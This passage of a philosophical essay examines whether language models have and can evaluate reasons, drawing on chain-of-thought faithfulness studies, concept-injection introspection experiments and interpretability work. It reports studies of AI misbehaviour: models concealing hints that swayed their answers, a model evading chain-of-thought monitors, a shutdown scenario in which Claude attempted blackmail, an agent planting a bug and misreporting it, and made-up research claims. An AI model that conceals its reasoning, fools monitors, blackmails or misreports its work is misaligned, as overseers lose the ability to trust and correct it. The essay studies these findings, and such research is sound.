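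### The whiteboard

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that the written steps are best understood as working memory. They ask us to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing our memory every ten seconds. In each interval we can read the board and add one word. We would write whatever helped us carry on after the next reset, perhaps in abbreviations nobody else could follow, and much of our thinking would never reach the board. A language model is in a similar position, because the text so far is all it receives when it produces the next token.

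Levy and colleagues' main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the ones before it, so it needs the first five to get to 42. But the list leaves out the rule, so it doesn't explain how the program got there. Another program might work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back, so "11, 11, 12, 15, 24" would work just as well. They conclude that a model's steps can be essential to its answer without explaining it, and that the model may not use its words in their ordinary English sense.

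I think the example supports a weaker conclusion. We can't learn the rule from the list, but we can learn what the first program calculated 42 from. If the numbers were reasons at all, they would be premises, and people also state premises without stating the rule that connects them to a conclusion. The program that adds 10 is more troubling, because anyone who read its list would get the premises wrong. Whether language models do anything like this is an empirical question, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on ordinary language may make models more likely to use words according to their meaning.

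The whiteboard analogy also makes a model seem to lose more information between steps than it does. Levy and colleagues note that the network recreates exactly the same internal states whenever it processes the same text. This is like rereading the board and having all our earlier thoughts again, including the ones we never wrote down. A later step can therefore depend on something that appears nowhere in the text.

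### Notes about a different maze

Written steps can also help a model without being premises. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. The standard search algorithm A* can solve such mazes and print a record of every square it considers. One network learnt from mazes and their solutions alone. Another also learnt to write the A* record before the solution. A third learnt from shuffled records, so each maze came with the right solution but the record of a search through a different maze. The researchers trained each network on 500,000 examples and tested it on new mazes of the same type.

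| What the network learnt to write | Correct paths | Correct paths that followed a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 10.0% | – |
| The right record, then the solution | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| A record from another maze, then the solution | 83.3% | 0% |

Further training that rewarded correct solutions raised the accuracy of the network with the shuffled records to 99.5%, but its records were still never valid. The network therefore can't have used those records as premises for working out its path, whatever other effect they had.

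Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the experiment, compares a chain of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he suggests that the words hardly matter as long as they help bring up something useful. The same article mentions a 2024 study in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. The group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), recommends against treating the text a model produces before its answer as a record of reasoning or thinking.

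This shows that steps can be useful without being premises, but some steps may still be premises. If one child does sums better after humming a tune, another child may still rely on her written working. The networks in the maze experiment had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens and had never learnt a language in which the records could mean anything else. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after retraining Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model, but they had also taught that model to write irrelevant records.

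The results for the network that learnt from the right records are harder to interpret. Nearly all its correct paths came after a valid record, as we would expect if it used the record to find the path, but it might also have found the path independently. On mazes harder than any in its training, a similar network produced a valid record for only about half of its correct paths. To find out whether a model relies on what it has written, we have to change the text and see whether its answer changes.

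### Changing the steps

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. More recent experiments have also had mixed results. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open models in which between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematical questions.

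Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Einstein and his counterparts on the other lists normally appeared more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's chain of thought saying, in the first person, that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. With this sentence, the expected item appeared in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists, 14% of Qwen3-8B's and 7% of Qwen3-235B's. With a cruder sentence that gave hatred of human beings as the reason, the figures were 26%, 8% and 8%.

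So what a model writes, or appears to have written, can make a large difference to its answer. But it is less clear that the inserted *reason* made the difference. A model that reasoned from hatred of human beings should have refused to list any of the great scientists of the twentieth century, not just Einstein, since all of them were human. The inserted text also contained a decision to leave Einstein out, and the models may simply have carried that out. A better test of whether models reason from the premises they are given would insert a false fact, like the 105 km in the train problem, without saying what to conclude from it.

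Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, come closer to this. They gave models a question with a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and kept chains of thought that didn't mention the professor. Placing such a chain after the same question without the hint made the professor's answer more likely for all three small models they first tested. The steps must have carried part of the hint's influence, presumably by making a case for that answer. The steps may therefore have been premises, even though the model would have written different ones if the hint had been different.

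### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reports what produced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that features such as a suggested answer could influence models' answers without being mentioned in their chains of thought. Chen and colleagues ran a larger test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and, where a hint had influenced the answer, checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to exploit the hints, the chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

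Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints were:

- the opinion of a Stanford professor;
- a claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation;
- a reordering of the options that always put the hinted answer first;
- a hidden label containing the "answer key";
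- a remark about which answer the automatic grader expected;
- a statement that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access.

Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in about 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint 79% of the time when it was a stolen answer, 54% when it was attributed to a professor and 36% when it was presented as their own earlier answer. The last figure may be low partly because of the method. That hint changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs, and a model that switched for some other reason would count as having concealed the hint.

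DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge counted more things as acknowledgement. So it makes little sense to treat a model's faithfulness as a fixed quantity like its size.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on which text one reads. In a rougher count by keywords, they referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The models may leave the hint out of the final answer as they leave out most of their working, though Young says they "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. Either way, an ordinary user is unlikely to see it, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models'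 raw chains of thought, as Quanta Magazine notes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that in a test on medical questions, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed a misleading hint in 74–85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its chain of thought, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the company as describing a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6.

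Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text could list everything that affected an answer. They had models answer the same question repeatedly. In 16 attempts, Gemma mentioned the professor at least once close to 90% of the time. The other small models did so less than 50% of the time, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints in hidden labels. However, only 36% of the mentions reported by their detection program were real, and more attempts mean more chances of a false alarm.

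Leaving something out is still different from getting something wrong. If Anna says she took an umbrella because it was raining, she hasn't misled anyone by not mentioning that the umbrella was by the door. But the hints in these experiments were not like the umbrella's location, because the models would have answered differently without them. Someone who recommends a restaurant for its fish may be telling the truth about the fish, but we would still want to know that her brother owns the restaurant.

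### Adding 36 and 59

A model can also describe a process that never took place. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses parallel paths, one of which estimates the sum while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

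According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks*, the mismatch arises because the model learnt to do arithmetic and to explain it separately. Its explanations come from human writing about sums, whereas training produced the parallel paths without anyone describing them. Advait Sarkar thinks the problem is more general. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar 2024), he points out that a model asked to explain an answer just runs again and produces more text, without consulting a record of how it produced the answer. He therefore calls the result an "exoplanation", something outside the process it is meant to explain.

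Sarkar is right that the request for an explanation doesn't give direct access to the network's workings. He also says that an explanation can't reflect the earlier process if the model has no information about that process, but the model probably has some. When it reads its own earlier answer, it recreates the internal states that led to that answer, and the new text can depend on them. Models may or may not use this information well, but nothing in the way they produce text prevents them from doing so.

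In the addition case, whether the schoolbook method is a good answer also depends on what we asked. It is an excellent justification if we asked why the sum is 95, since anyone who follows it can check the sum. But if we asked how the model got 95, it is a false description of the model's own process.

### A false explanation and a real reason

A model that gives an unfaithful explanation of its answer may still have had a reason for it, since people can be wrong about their reasons without lacking them. Siegel's customer in the post office based her belief that the clerk was kind on his tone of voice and the way he handled packages. If someone asked her why she believed it, she might say that he had smiled, even if his smile made no difference to her. Her explanation would be false, but her belief would still be based on his voice and his handling of the packages.

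In the addition case, the model misdescribed how it added 36 and 59, but not which numbers it was adding. Its answer depended on those numbers, and they make 95 the right answer. If the assistant can have reasons at all, the two numbers are better candidates than the parallel paths, which seem more like what happens in Anna's brain when she remembers that 6 and 9 make 15.

The hint experiments make it easier to suppose that the models had reasons. To show that a chain of thought leaves something out, the researchers had to identify something that affected the answer, and often it was a consideration in favour of that answer. A professor's opinion that the answer is C is a reason to choose C, and so is a stolen answer key that lists C. A model that switches to C without mentioning the professor has moved in the direction the evidence supports. But it may have switched only because the letter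 C appeared, and not in response to a reason. We could test this by mentioning C just as prominently in a way that is no evidence for it.

Models present nearly the opposite difficulty from animals. A gazelle may have a reason for running but gives no explanation, so we vary its circumstances and watch what it does. A model gives explanations whenever we ask, but they may not state its reasons. If Tom says he no longer trusts Amy because her weather reports are often wrong, his saying so is evidence that this is his reason. The same sentence from a model would be much weaker evidence, since the model could be imitating people like Tom.

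Hao and colleagues' follow-up shows that asking models for their reasons may achieve little. When asked why they had left out Einstein or his counterparts, the models mostly gave reasons unrelated to the inserted text, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists. They repeated the crude inserted reason in 1–18% of cases, depending on the model, and the milder one in 14–71%, with only one of the three models repeating the milder reason most of the time. But the researchers counted an answer as honest only if it repeated the inserted reason, and even that answer would have been partly wrong if the models had merely carried out the inserted decision.

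### Being held to a reason

All of this treats a stated reason as a *report* of what moved the speaker. On a view that goes back to Brandom, stating a reason is more like making a promise. The speaker commits herself to defending the reason if others challenge it, accepting what follows from it, and withdrawing it if she can't defend it.

Suppose Anna votes against hiring a man and says it was because he has no experience, when in fact she was put off by his tie. Her statement is false as a report of why she voted that way, but her colleagues can still hold her to it. If she supports another candidate with no experience the following week, they can ask what the difference is, and she will have to find one, change her vote or admit that experience wasn't the issue. Her statement matters because it commits her, whatever led her to make it.

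By this standard, an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a model says it left Einstein off a list of scientists because he overshadows the others, a user can test that reason by asking for the five greatest playwrights and checking whether Shakespeare is missing. If he is on the list, she can point out the inconsistency, and the model may revise one of the lists. Within a single conversation, a model can do much of what Brandom describes, because its earlier statements remain in the text and can affect what it writes next.

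But the commitment usually doesn't last beyond the conversation. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so unless the software passes on a record, a new one begins with no trace of what the model said. The model may give another user the opposite reason an hour later. A person can forget her commitments too, but other people remember them, and breaking them can damage her reputation.

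Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in well-known legal databases. The exchange had the form Brandom describes, a challenge followed by a defence. But the defence turned out to be false, and the court sanctioned the lawyers. They had treated ChatGPT as vouching for the cases, although only they could be held responsible for them.

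A defender of the model may be right that this reflects how courts happen to treat software, and that a system with a lasting memory and something to lose might be answerable for what it says. But even a perfectly reliable commitment wouldn't show what led to the model's original answer. If Anna voted against every inexperienced candidate from then on, she would be keeping her word, but she would still have rejected the first one because of the tie.

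## Can current models evaluate their own reasons?

Anna's colleagues can hold her to the reason she gave for voting against the man, his lack of experience, but only she can admit to herself that his tie put her off and then ask whether a tie is any reason to reject someone. We can't rule out that a language model could do this just because it computes and only produces text, any more than we could conclude that chimpanzees don't evaluate their reasons because they can't state them.

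### Marking an argument and examining oneself

Current models can write about reasons. If a user asks whether an ugly tie is a reason to turn down a job applicant, a model will write a sensible paragraph explaining that it isn't. But the model learnt from a vast number of similar paragraphs, so its answer alone is poor evidence that it judges anything.

*Checking a written argument for errors* is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model reads an unfamiliar proof and finds the line that divides by zero. It has apparently judged that one line doesn't support the next, which Melis and Monsó would call a thought about evidence, though not about anyone's mind. But a model can check anyone's argument this way. When it checks its own chain of thought, the text may leave out what produced its answer. If a professor's opinion led it to answer C, it could find no fault with its written case for C and never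 consider whether it should have trusted the professor.

To evaluate *its own* reasons, a model would have to represent part of its internal state as inclining it towards an answer, and judge how well that part supports the answer. Most of the relevant experiments test only whether a model can tell what is in its internal state.

### An injected thought

A model will usually answer questions about its internal state whether or not it can detect that state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by changing the internal state in a known way and asking the model about the change. To find the pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought,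 added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when researchers injected a concept about two thirds of the way through the network, at the strength that worked best. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought *before* mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

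The order matters because a model can also learn about itself by reading what it has written. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence where it made no sense, and only then said that it had detected an injected thought. Similarly, a person might blurt out a name and conclude that she must have been thinking of someone.

Lindsey found that the injection didn't lead the model to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", which is evidence against the idea that it just makes the model more inclined to say "yes". The model also still succeeded 18% of the time when Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. This suggests that it doesn't claim to detect a thought just because doing so lets it talk about dust.

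Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and the dependence must not run through the model's own output. The model must also represent the state as its own before describing it. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown this last condition directly, but argues for it indirectly. If researchers stimulate the concept of love in a model and ask what it is thinking about, it may say "love" simply because the stimulation makes that word likely. To say that it notices an *unexpected* thought, the model must do more than produce the word made likely by the stimulation.

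This is right, but whatever more is required might be quite simple. Lindsey suggests that a mechanism may detect when activity differs from what the context makes likely. A person can feel that something is off about a room without thinking about her own perception of it. Similarly, a model could detect that "dust" doesn't belong in the conversation without representing "dust" as one of its thoughts.

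### Alarms and false alarms

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment on models that anyone can download, mainly Gemma3-27B, using 500 concepts. Some of its researchers also work at Anthropic, so it isn't a fully independent check. Like the original experiment, it found moderate detection rates and no false alarms with the original question. When the researchers asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, the model detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms.

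Before the later training that turns a model into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 42% of trials, whether or not there was one. It could already write the kind of reports an introspective machine would write, but these reports were unrelated to its internal state.

The researchers also tested versions of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, from each stage of its training. After learning to imitate good answers, the model still couldn't tell real injections from imaginary ones. The ability appeared at the next stage, when developers trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The pairs didn't have to be about any particular subject. This counts against the suggestion that the model had only memorised what to say about injected thoughts, although we still don't know why this training has that effect.

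The researchers traced the ability to detect an injected thought to two groups of features. One group makes the model answer "no" by default. The other responds to many kinds of disturbance and switches the first group off. Largely separate mechanisms in later layers then name the concept. So the detection mechanism seems to register that something was injected without identifying what it was.

A more deflationary explanation is that some concepts happen to push the model towards "yes". If so, when adding the difference between two concepts pushes it towards "yes", adding the opposite difference should push it towards "no". But among the more detectable concepts, both directions led to detections for 23% of pairs. The researchers conclude that such a push explains some of the detections but not all.

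Models may also detect more than they report. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern behind Gemma's refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. The model had apparently learned in training to deny having thoughts, even when there was something to detect. A low detection rate is therefore a poor guide to what a model can detect, and the 20% figure for Opus 4.1 is an even poorer guide to the models that have since replaced it.

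The result also depends on the role the model is answering in. Gemma did best when it answered as the assistant. When the researchers recast the exchange as a conversation between characters called Alice and Bob, or as a story about an AI, it began to report injections that hadn't happened. We would expect this if the model's answers as the assistant depend on the state of the network, while its answers in a story depend on what would make a good story.

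### Did it mean to say "bread"?

A model that detects an injected concept such as "dust" hasn't yet evaluated a reason, because the concept doesn't count in favour of anything. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether models can evaluate their reasons, because the internal state there is relevant to a question the model has to answer.

Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, and Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no similar effect, so the model's answer depended on whether the concept had been present before the word.

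This is a reasonable way to check whether one meant to say something, because the earlier presence of "bread" is evidence that the reply was the model's own. But the model may only have responded to that evidence, as the gazelle responds to a rustle. The experiment did not require it to consider whether the evidence was reliable. Here the evidence was misleading, and the model usually could not detect this.

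The model also made up explanations of why bread had come to mind, when the real cause was Lindsey's injection. Yet its answer about whether it had meant the word did depend on its internal state. So even when introspection informs some of what a model says about itself, we can't assume that it informs the rest.

The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network, whereas detecting injected thoughts worked best at about two thirds. Lindsey infers that introspection relies on several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability. Evaluating one's own reasons would presumably require something more general, since reasons can be about anything.

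### Thinking about not thinking

The Jacobian lens, which measures how strongly an internal state disposes a model to say each word, might directly detect a thought about a thought. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about a given subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It copied the sentence perfectly, but "bridge" still appeared in its internal state. In 40 such tests, words beginning with "fail" also appeared 93% of the time and "damn" 82% of the time. Before assistant training, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared when the researchers told either version of the model to think about the bridge.

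The researchers tentatively call this a "trace of metacognition". The model seems annoyed at its own failure, but they point out that the instruction alone might have produced the words. People told not to think about something usually fail, so a model could associate the instruction with failure without registering that it has failed. Comparing successful and failed trials could test this, but the model almost never succeeded with these instructions.

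The small part of the internal state that the lens can express, which mattered most in answering two-step questions, also accounts for most of what a model can report. When the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, changing only this part put a different sport among its five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they changed everything else.

They compare this part to the *global workspace*, from the theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available for speech and reasoning. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces replies from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who developed a version of that theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention that Anthropic was still changing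 its report during their exchanges with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions.

Even if the resemblance is close, making information available differs from representing it as one's own thought. Anna can report that the streets are wet without thinking about her belief that they are. The researchers leave open whether these states represent the model's other states or are just ordinary representations that the model can use more widely. They mention a type of theory in which a higher-order state marks how reliable another state is instead of repeating its content. Such a marker would be very close to an evaluation of a reason, and they speculate that words such as "fake" may work this way.

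### Knowing what one knows

Someone who evaluates her reasons should be less confident when they are poor. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. In a review of earlier work, Lindsey reports that Kadavath and colleagues found larger models reasonably well calibrated when the options appeared in the right format. The researchers also succeeded in training models to predict whether they knew an answer. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early language model, to put its uncertainty into words, and it remained moderately well calibrated on different kinds of question.

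Peter Carruthers' explanation of the macaques that declined memory tests would also fit much of this. A model that is only weakly inclined towards each of four answers will give each a low probability, whether or not it represents its own uncertainty. An earlier finding that Lindsey describes suggests that predicting whether one knows the answer needn't be more introspective. In one Claude model, the mechanism that determines whether a name is familiar seems to work separately from the mechanism that retrieves facts about the person. Such a model could answer "I don't know" because the name is unfamiliar, without first trying and failing to retrieve the facts.

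Plunkett and colleagues, also in Lindsey's review, studied something closer to reasons. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly chosen weights for various attributes. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of its choices. If it had been choosing flats, it might have reported that it gave price twice as much weight as size. The report would show that it knew how much price influenced its choices, but would not be a judgement about how much price should influence them. Similarly, Anna could know exactly how much ties influence her without asking whether they should.

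### Catching mistakes and distrusting sources

Models sometimes reject what they appear to have said. The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens wrote the beginnings of some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers. Some began with a false statement, such as the wrong capital of a country, and others with a choice that obviously didn't suit the person described. The model went on to argue for these answers only 3% of the time. In nearly all other cases, it corrected itself or stopped.

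A model can catch errors by comparing conclusions with what it already knows, without evaluating any reasons. If it already represents Paris as the capital of France, it has an overriding defeater for the claim that the capital is Lyon. To find out whether it can assess a step in an argument, we could give it a faulty argument for a true conclusion. A model that only checks conclusions against what it knows would accept the argument.

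The model behaved quite differently when the imposed answer went against its preferences, for example about whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. It argued for the imposed answer 88% of the time, despite the "BUT" in its internal state. So a model can argue fluently for an answer while its internal state registers something against it, and someone who saw only the text would think the model had no reservations.

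Distrusting a source would be better evidence that a model can evaluate its reasons. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web for news of AI research, and the tester returned invented results saying that Anthropic had closed its research team on the subject and released unsafe models. The words "fake", "fraud" and "injection" appeared in the model's internal state as it read the results, and it then ignored them in its reply. It apparently judged the source and not just the claims. But its standards of evidence can't have been very high, because it also filled the reply with research progress it had made up.

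A larger experiment tested whether such judgements affect what a model does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. In 180 runs, it never tried to blackmail him, and it often wrote that the situation was obviously a test. The researchers then suppressed the model's internal representations of "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

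The model's suspicion therefore affected its behaviour. If the emails are fake, they are no longer evidence that anyone is about to shut the assistant down, and a model that reasoned this way would be responding to an undermining defeater. But discovering that it is in a test also gives the model a new reason to behave well, since somebody is watching. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. It would be more informative to tell a model that a source is unreliable when nothing else depends on it, and see whether the model goes back to having no opinion, as Tom should when he learns about Amy's weather reports.

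### Could a model have the concept of a thought?

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models can't form mental states about mental states at all. He leaves open whether they can have intentions about other things. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. It has to start with some causal assumptions.
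2. Standard language models learn from statistical associations and start with no causal assumptions.
3. So they don't understand causation.
4. To have the concept of a belief, a pain or any other mental state, one must understand what causes such states and what they cause.
5. So language models have no concepts of mental states, and can't form mental states about them.

The first two premises come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates the problem with church records from Murcia in Spain, kept between 1600 and 1836. On any given day, rain was 71% more likely if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Perhaps prayer causes rain, or perhaps people pray during droughts and the weather conditions that cause droughts tend to lead to rain later. The association is the same in both cases, but praying for rain tomorrow would help only in the first.

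Premise 2 seems the most doubtful. The text that models learn from includes reports of experiments and explanations of why one thing leads to another, as well as records of how often rain follows prayer. Tiehen could reply that a system with no grasp of causation wouldn't understand the word "cause" in such explanations. But many models also learn by acting. A model that changes a line of code, runs the program and gets a different result has intervened, and the priests' records include no interventions. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial, and is mainly interested in what follows if it is true.

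Tiehen also has to explain why models do fairly well on tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states. In a typical test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look. Tiehen replies that models reach the right answer by a different kind of mechanism from ours, not by using a causal theory of other minds, and that they lack a form of behaviour we should expect if they had such a theory. Millière and Buckner make a more general point that supports his caution. A model can pass a test because its training text contained the same test, or because some superficial feature of the question reveals the answer.

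But a model might still attribute beliefs to others through a different mechanism from ours, just as Claude can add 36 and 59 using a method children aren't taught at school. The important questions are whether the model represents where Sally *thinks* the ball is separately from where it is, and whether changing only that representation would change the model's prediction.

If Tiehen is right, the experiments on injected thoughts show less than they seem to. The phrase "injected thought" came from the question, and a model with no concept of a thought could use it for any disturbance in its internal state. A model also couldn't think that a professor's opinion *made* it favour C, but it could still evaluate some evidence. To distrust Amy, Tom needs to know only that her reports are right half the time, and Pearl thinks these systems learn that sort of association well.

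### Is a correction only a learned pattern of text?

A model that writes "Wait, that can't be right" and corrects a sum may have learnt where corrections usually come, since people often write such things after a mistake. Dogs may learn to distrust an informant through repeated disappointments, which makes their behaviour hard to interpret. A model could likewise withdraw a claim when its source turns out to be a liar without evaluating anything, because it has read many passages in which people do so.

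A model may really be evaluating its reasons when it corrects itself, even if it learnt to do so from examples, just as Anna learnt to check her sums at school. It depends on whether the model is responding to the mistake or only to familiar wording. Millière and Buckner recommend testing models on new material that differs from their training in controlled ways. They cite a study in which models that had only seen verbs right next to their subjects still made the two agree when many words separated them. A similar test of self-correction would use invented topics and unfamiliar kinds of mistake, so that no familiar wording shows where the mistake is.

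Passing this test would show that a model can check arguments, but not that it can evaluate its own reasons. To test that, we would need to distinguish the reasons that influenced its answer from those that merely appear in the text. Suppose a model reads two reports, one from a professor and one from a journalist, which both favour C. By altering its internal state, researchers find that its answer depended on the professor's report and hardly at all on the journalist's. In some conversations they then tell it that the professor is unreliable, and in others that the journalist is. If the model is following a learned pattern of text, it should retreat from C by about the same amount in both cases, since the conversations look alike. A model that merely responds to its evidence might retreat further when the professor is discredited, because its answer depended on that report. A model would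 seem to meet the standard we apply to Anna if it could also state, before anyone discredits either source, which one it is relying on and whether it should be, and if that answer changed when researchers made it rely on the other.

Another experiment with the Jacobian lens suggests that training a model to write about reasons can also change how it behaves. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it only on good written answers. They then tested it on 27 cases in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. They asked the model only to report on progress, not to reflect. On a scale where 1 means presenting the planted bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" now appeared in its internal state, and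 when the researchers suppressed them, the score rose back to 0.22.

A pattern that a model learnt as text can guide what it does even when it isn't writing such text. That makes the contrast between learned text and real evaluation less sharp. But the word "honestly" may make the model more candid in general, as a sign on the wall might make Anna more careful at interviews. We could test this by giving the model cases in which the bug is real but looks planted. If it is weighing the evidence, it should report the bug with confidence. If it has only learnt to confess, it will confess to something the agent didn't do.

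## When may a model's behaviour be explained by its reasons?

Lucie, the mortgage applicant in Cappelen and Dever's story, wants to know why the bank's program, SmartCredit, gave her a score of only 550. The bank shows her the 100,000 or so numbers that went into the program and the calculations that followed. It can point to her income, her credit card payments and the people she follows on Twitter, but it can't tell her how SmartCredit assessed any of them. She wonders whether the problem was having a low income, making some late payments in her early twenties, or following several fans of French film.

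### Three answers for Lucie

When Lucie asks "why?", she could be asking what *caused* the score, what the system's *reason* for it was, or what would *justify* refusing her. The bank might be able to answer any one of these questions but not the others.

Suppose the bank deletes the French film fans from a copy of Lucie's file, and her score rises to 640. It does the same with other applicants' files and finds that SmartCredit treats following such people as a sign that someone won't repay. If a program like this can have reasons, that was its reason for lowering Lucie's score. The bank may still not know which calculations lowered it. Nor does a taste for French film hold up as a justification for refusing anyone a mortgage.

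Suppose that Lucie earns far too little to repay the loan. A bank official who looks at her file may honestly write that she can't have the mortgage because of her income. Her low income is a good normative reason for refusing her. But if SmartCredit would have given the same score to a millionaire with Lucie's Twitter account, Lucie's income didn't cause the score and wasn't the system's reason for it.

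Or perhaps a faulty memory chip turned a 7 into a 5 just before the score appeared, so Lucie got 550 instead of 750. Then we know exactly what caused the score, but SmartCredit had no reason for giving her the lower one, because nothing about Lucie led to the difference. If she can easily afford the mortgage, nothing justifies the refusal either.

### What a reason explanation needs

To show that SmartCredit marked Lucie down because she had paid late, the bank would need evidence of three things.

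1. **A state with the right content.** Something in the system must represent her late payments. If the same internal state is just as active for punctual customers under 25, it may represent youth instead.
2. **An effect on the output.** Changing that state should change the score. A system can register that someone paid late without using the information, just as Gemma's internal state contained "Texas" at a point where it no longer affected the answer.
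3. **Correct predictions for changed cases.** An otherwise identical applicant who paid on time should score higher. If the late payments turn out to belong to another customer with the same name, correcting the file should raise Lucie's score. And if a score falls when a file contains the phrase "never late", the system is reacting to a word and not to a fact about the applicant.

The last requirement makes it harder to invent an explanation that fits only one case. None of the three requires the system to be able to state or evaluate its reason, so a reason explanation could be true of a system that can do neither.

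### Logging a system's reasons

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that to explain what AI systems do, researchers should look for *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system doesn't show whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition it represents. A lending program that represents members of some group as often being denied loans might believe that this happens, or it might be trying to make it happen.

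Chalmers proposes a long-term project called *thought logging*, in which a separate program would list an AI system's most important attitudes as they occur. In his simplified example, the log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. *Reason logging* would add links from each attitude to any earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it.

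A log like this would come close to giving Lucie what she wants, but something can play a substantial role in forming an attitude without being a reason for it. A log of the mind of Boghossian's habitual depressive would wrongly record his having fun as his reason for believing that there is so much suffering. To avoid this, the program would need to check what happens when the earlier attitude changes, as researchers did when they replaced Texas with California.

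Current methods, as Chalmers describes them, could supply parts of a log. Researchers can use a *probe* to find out what information a state carries. A probe is a small program like the one that read the Othello board off a model's internal states. But researchers usually need to know the right answers before they can train a probe, and they need a new one for each proposition.

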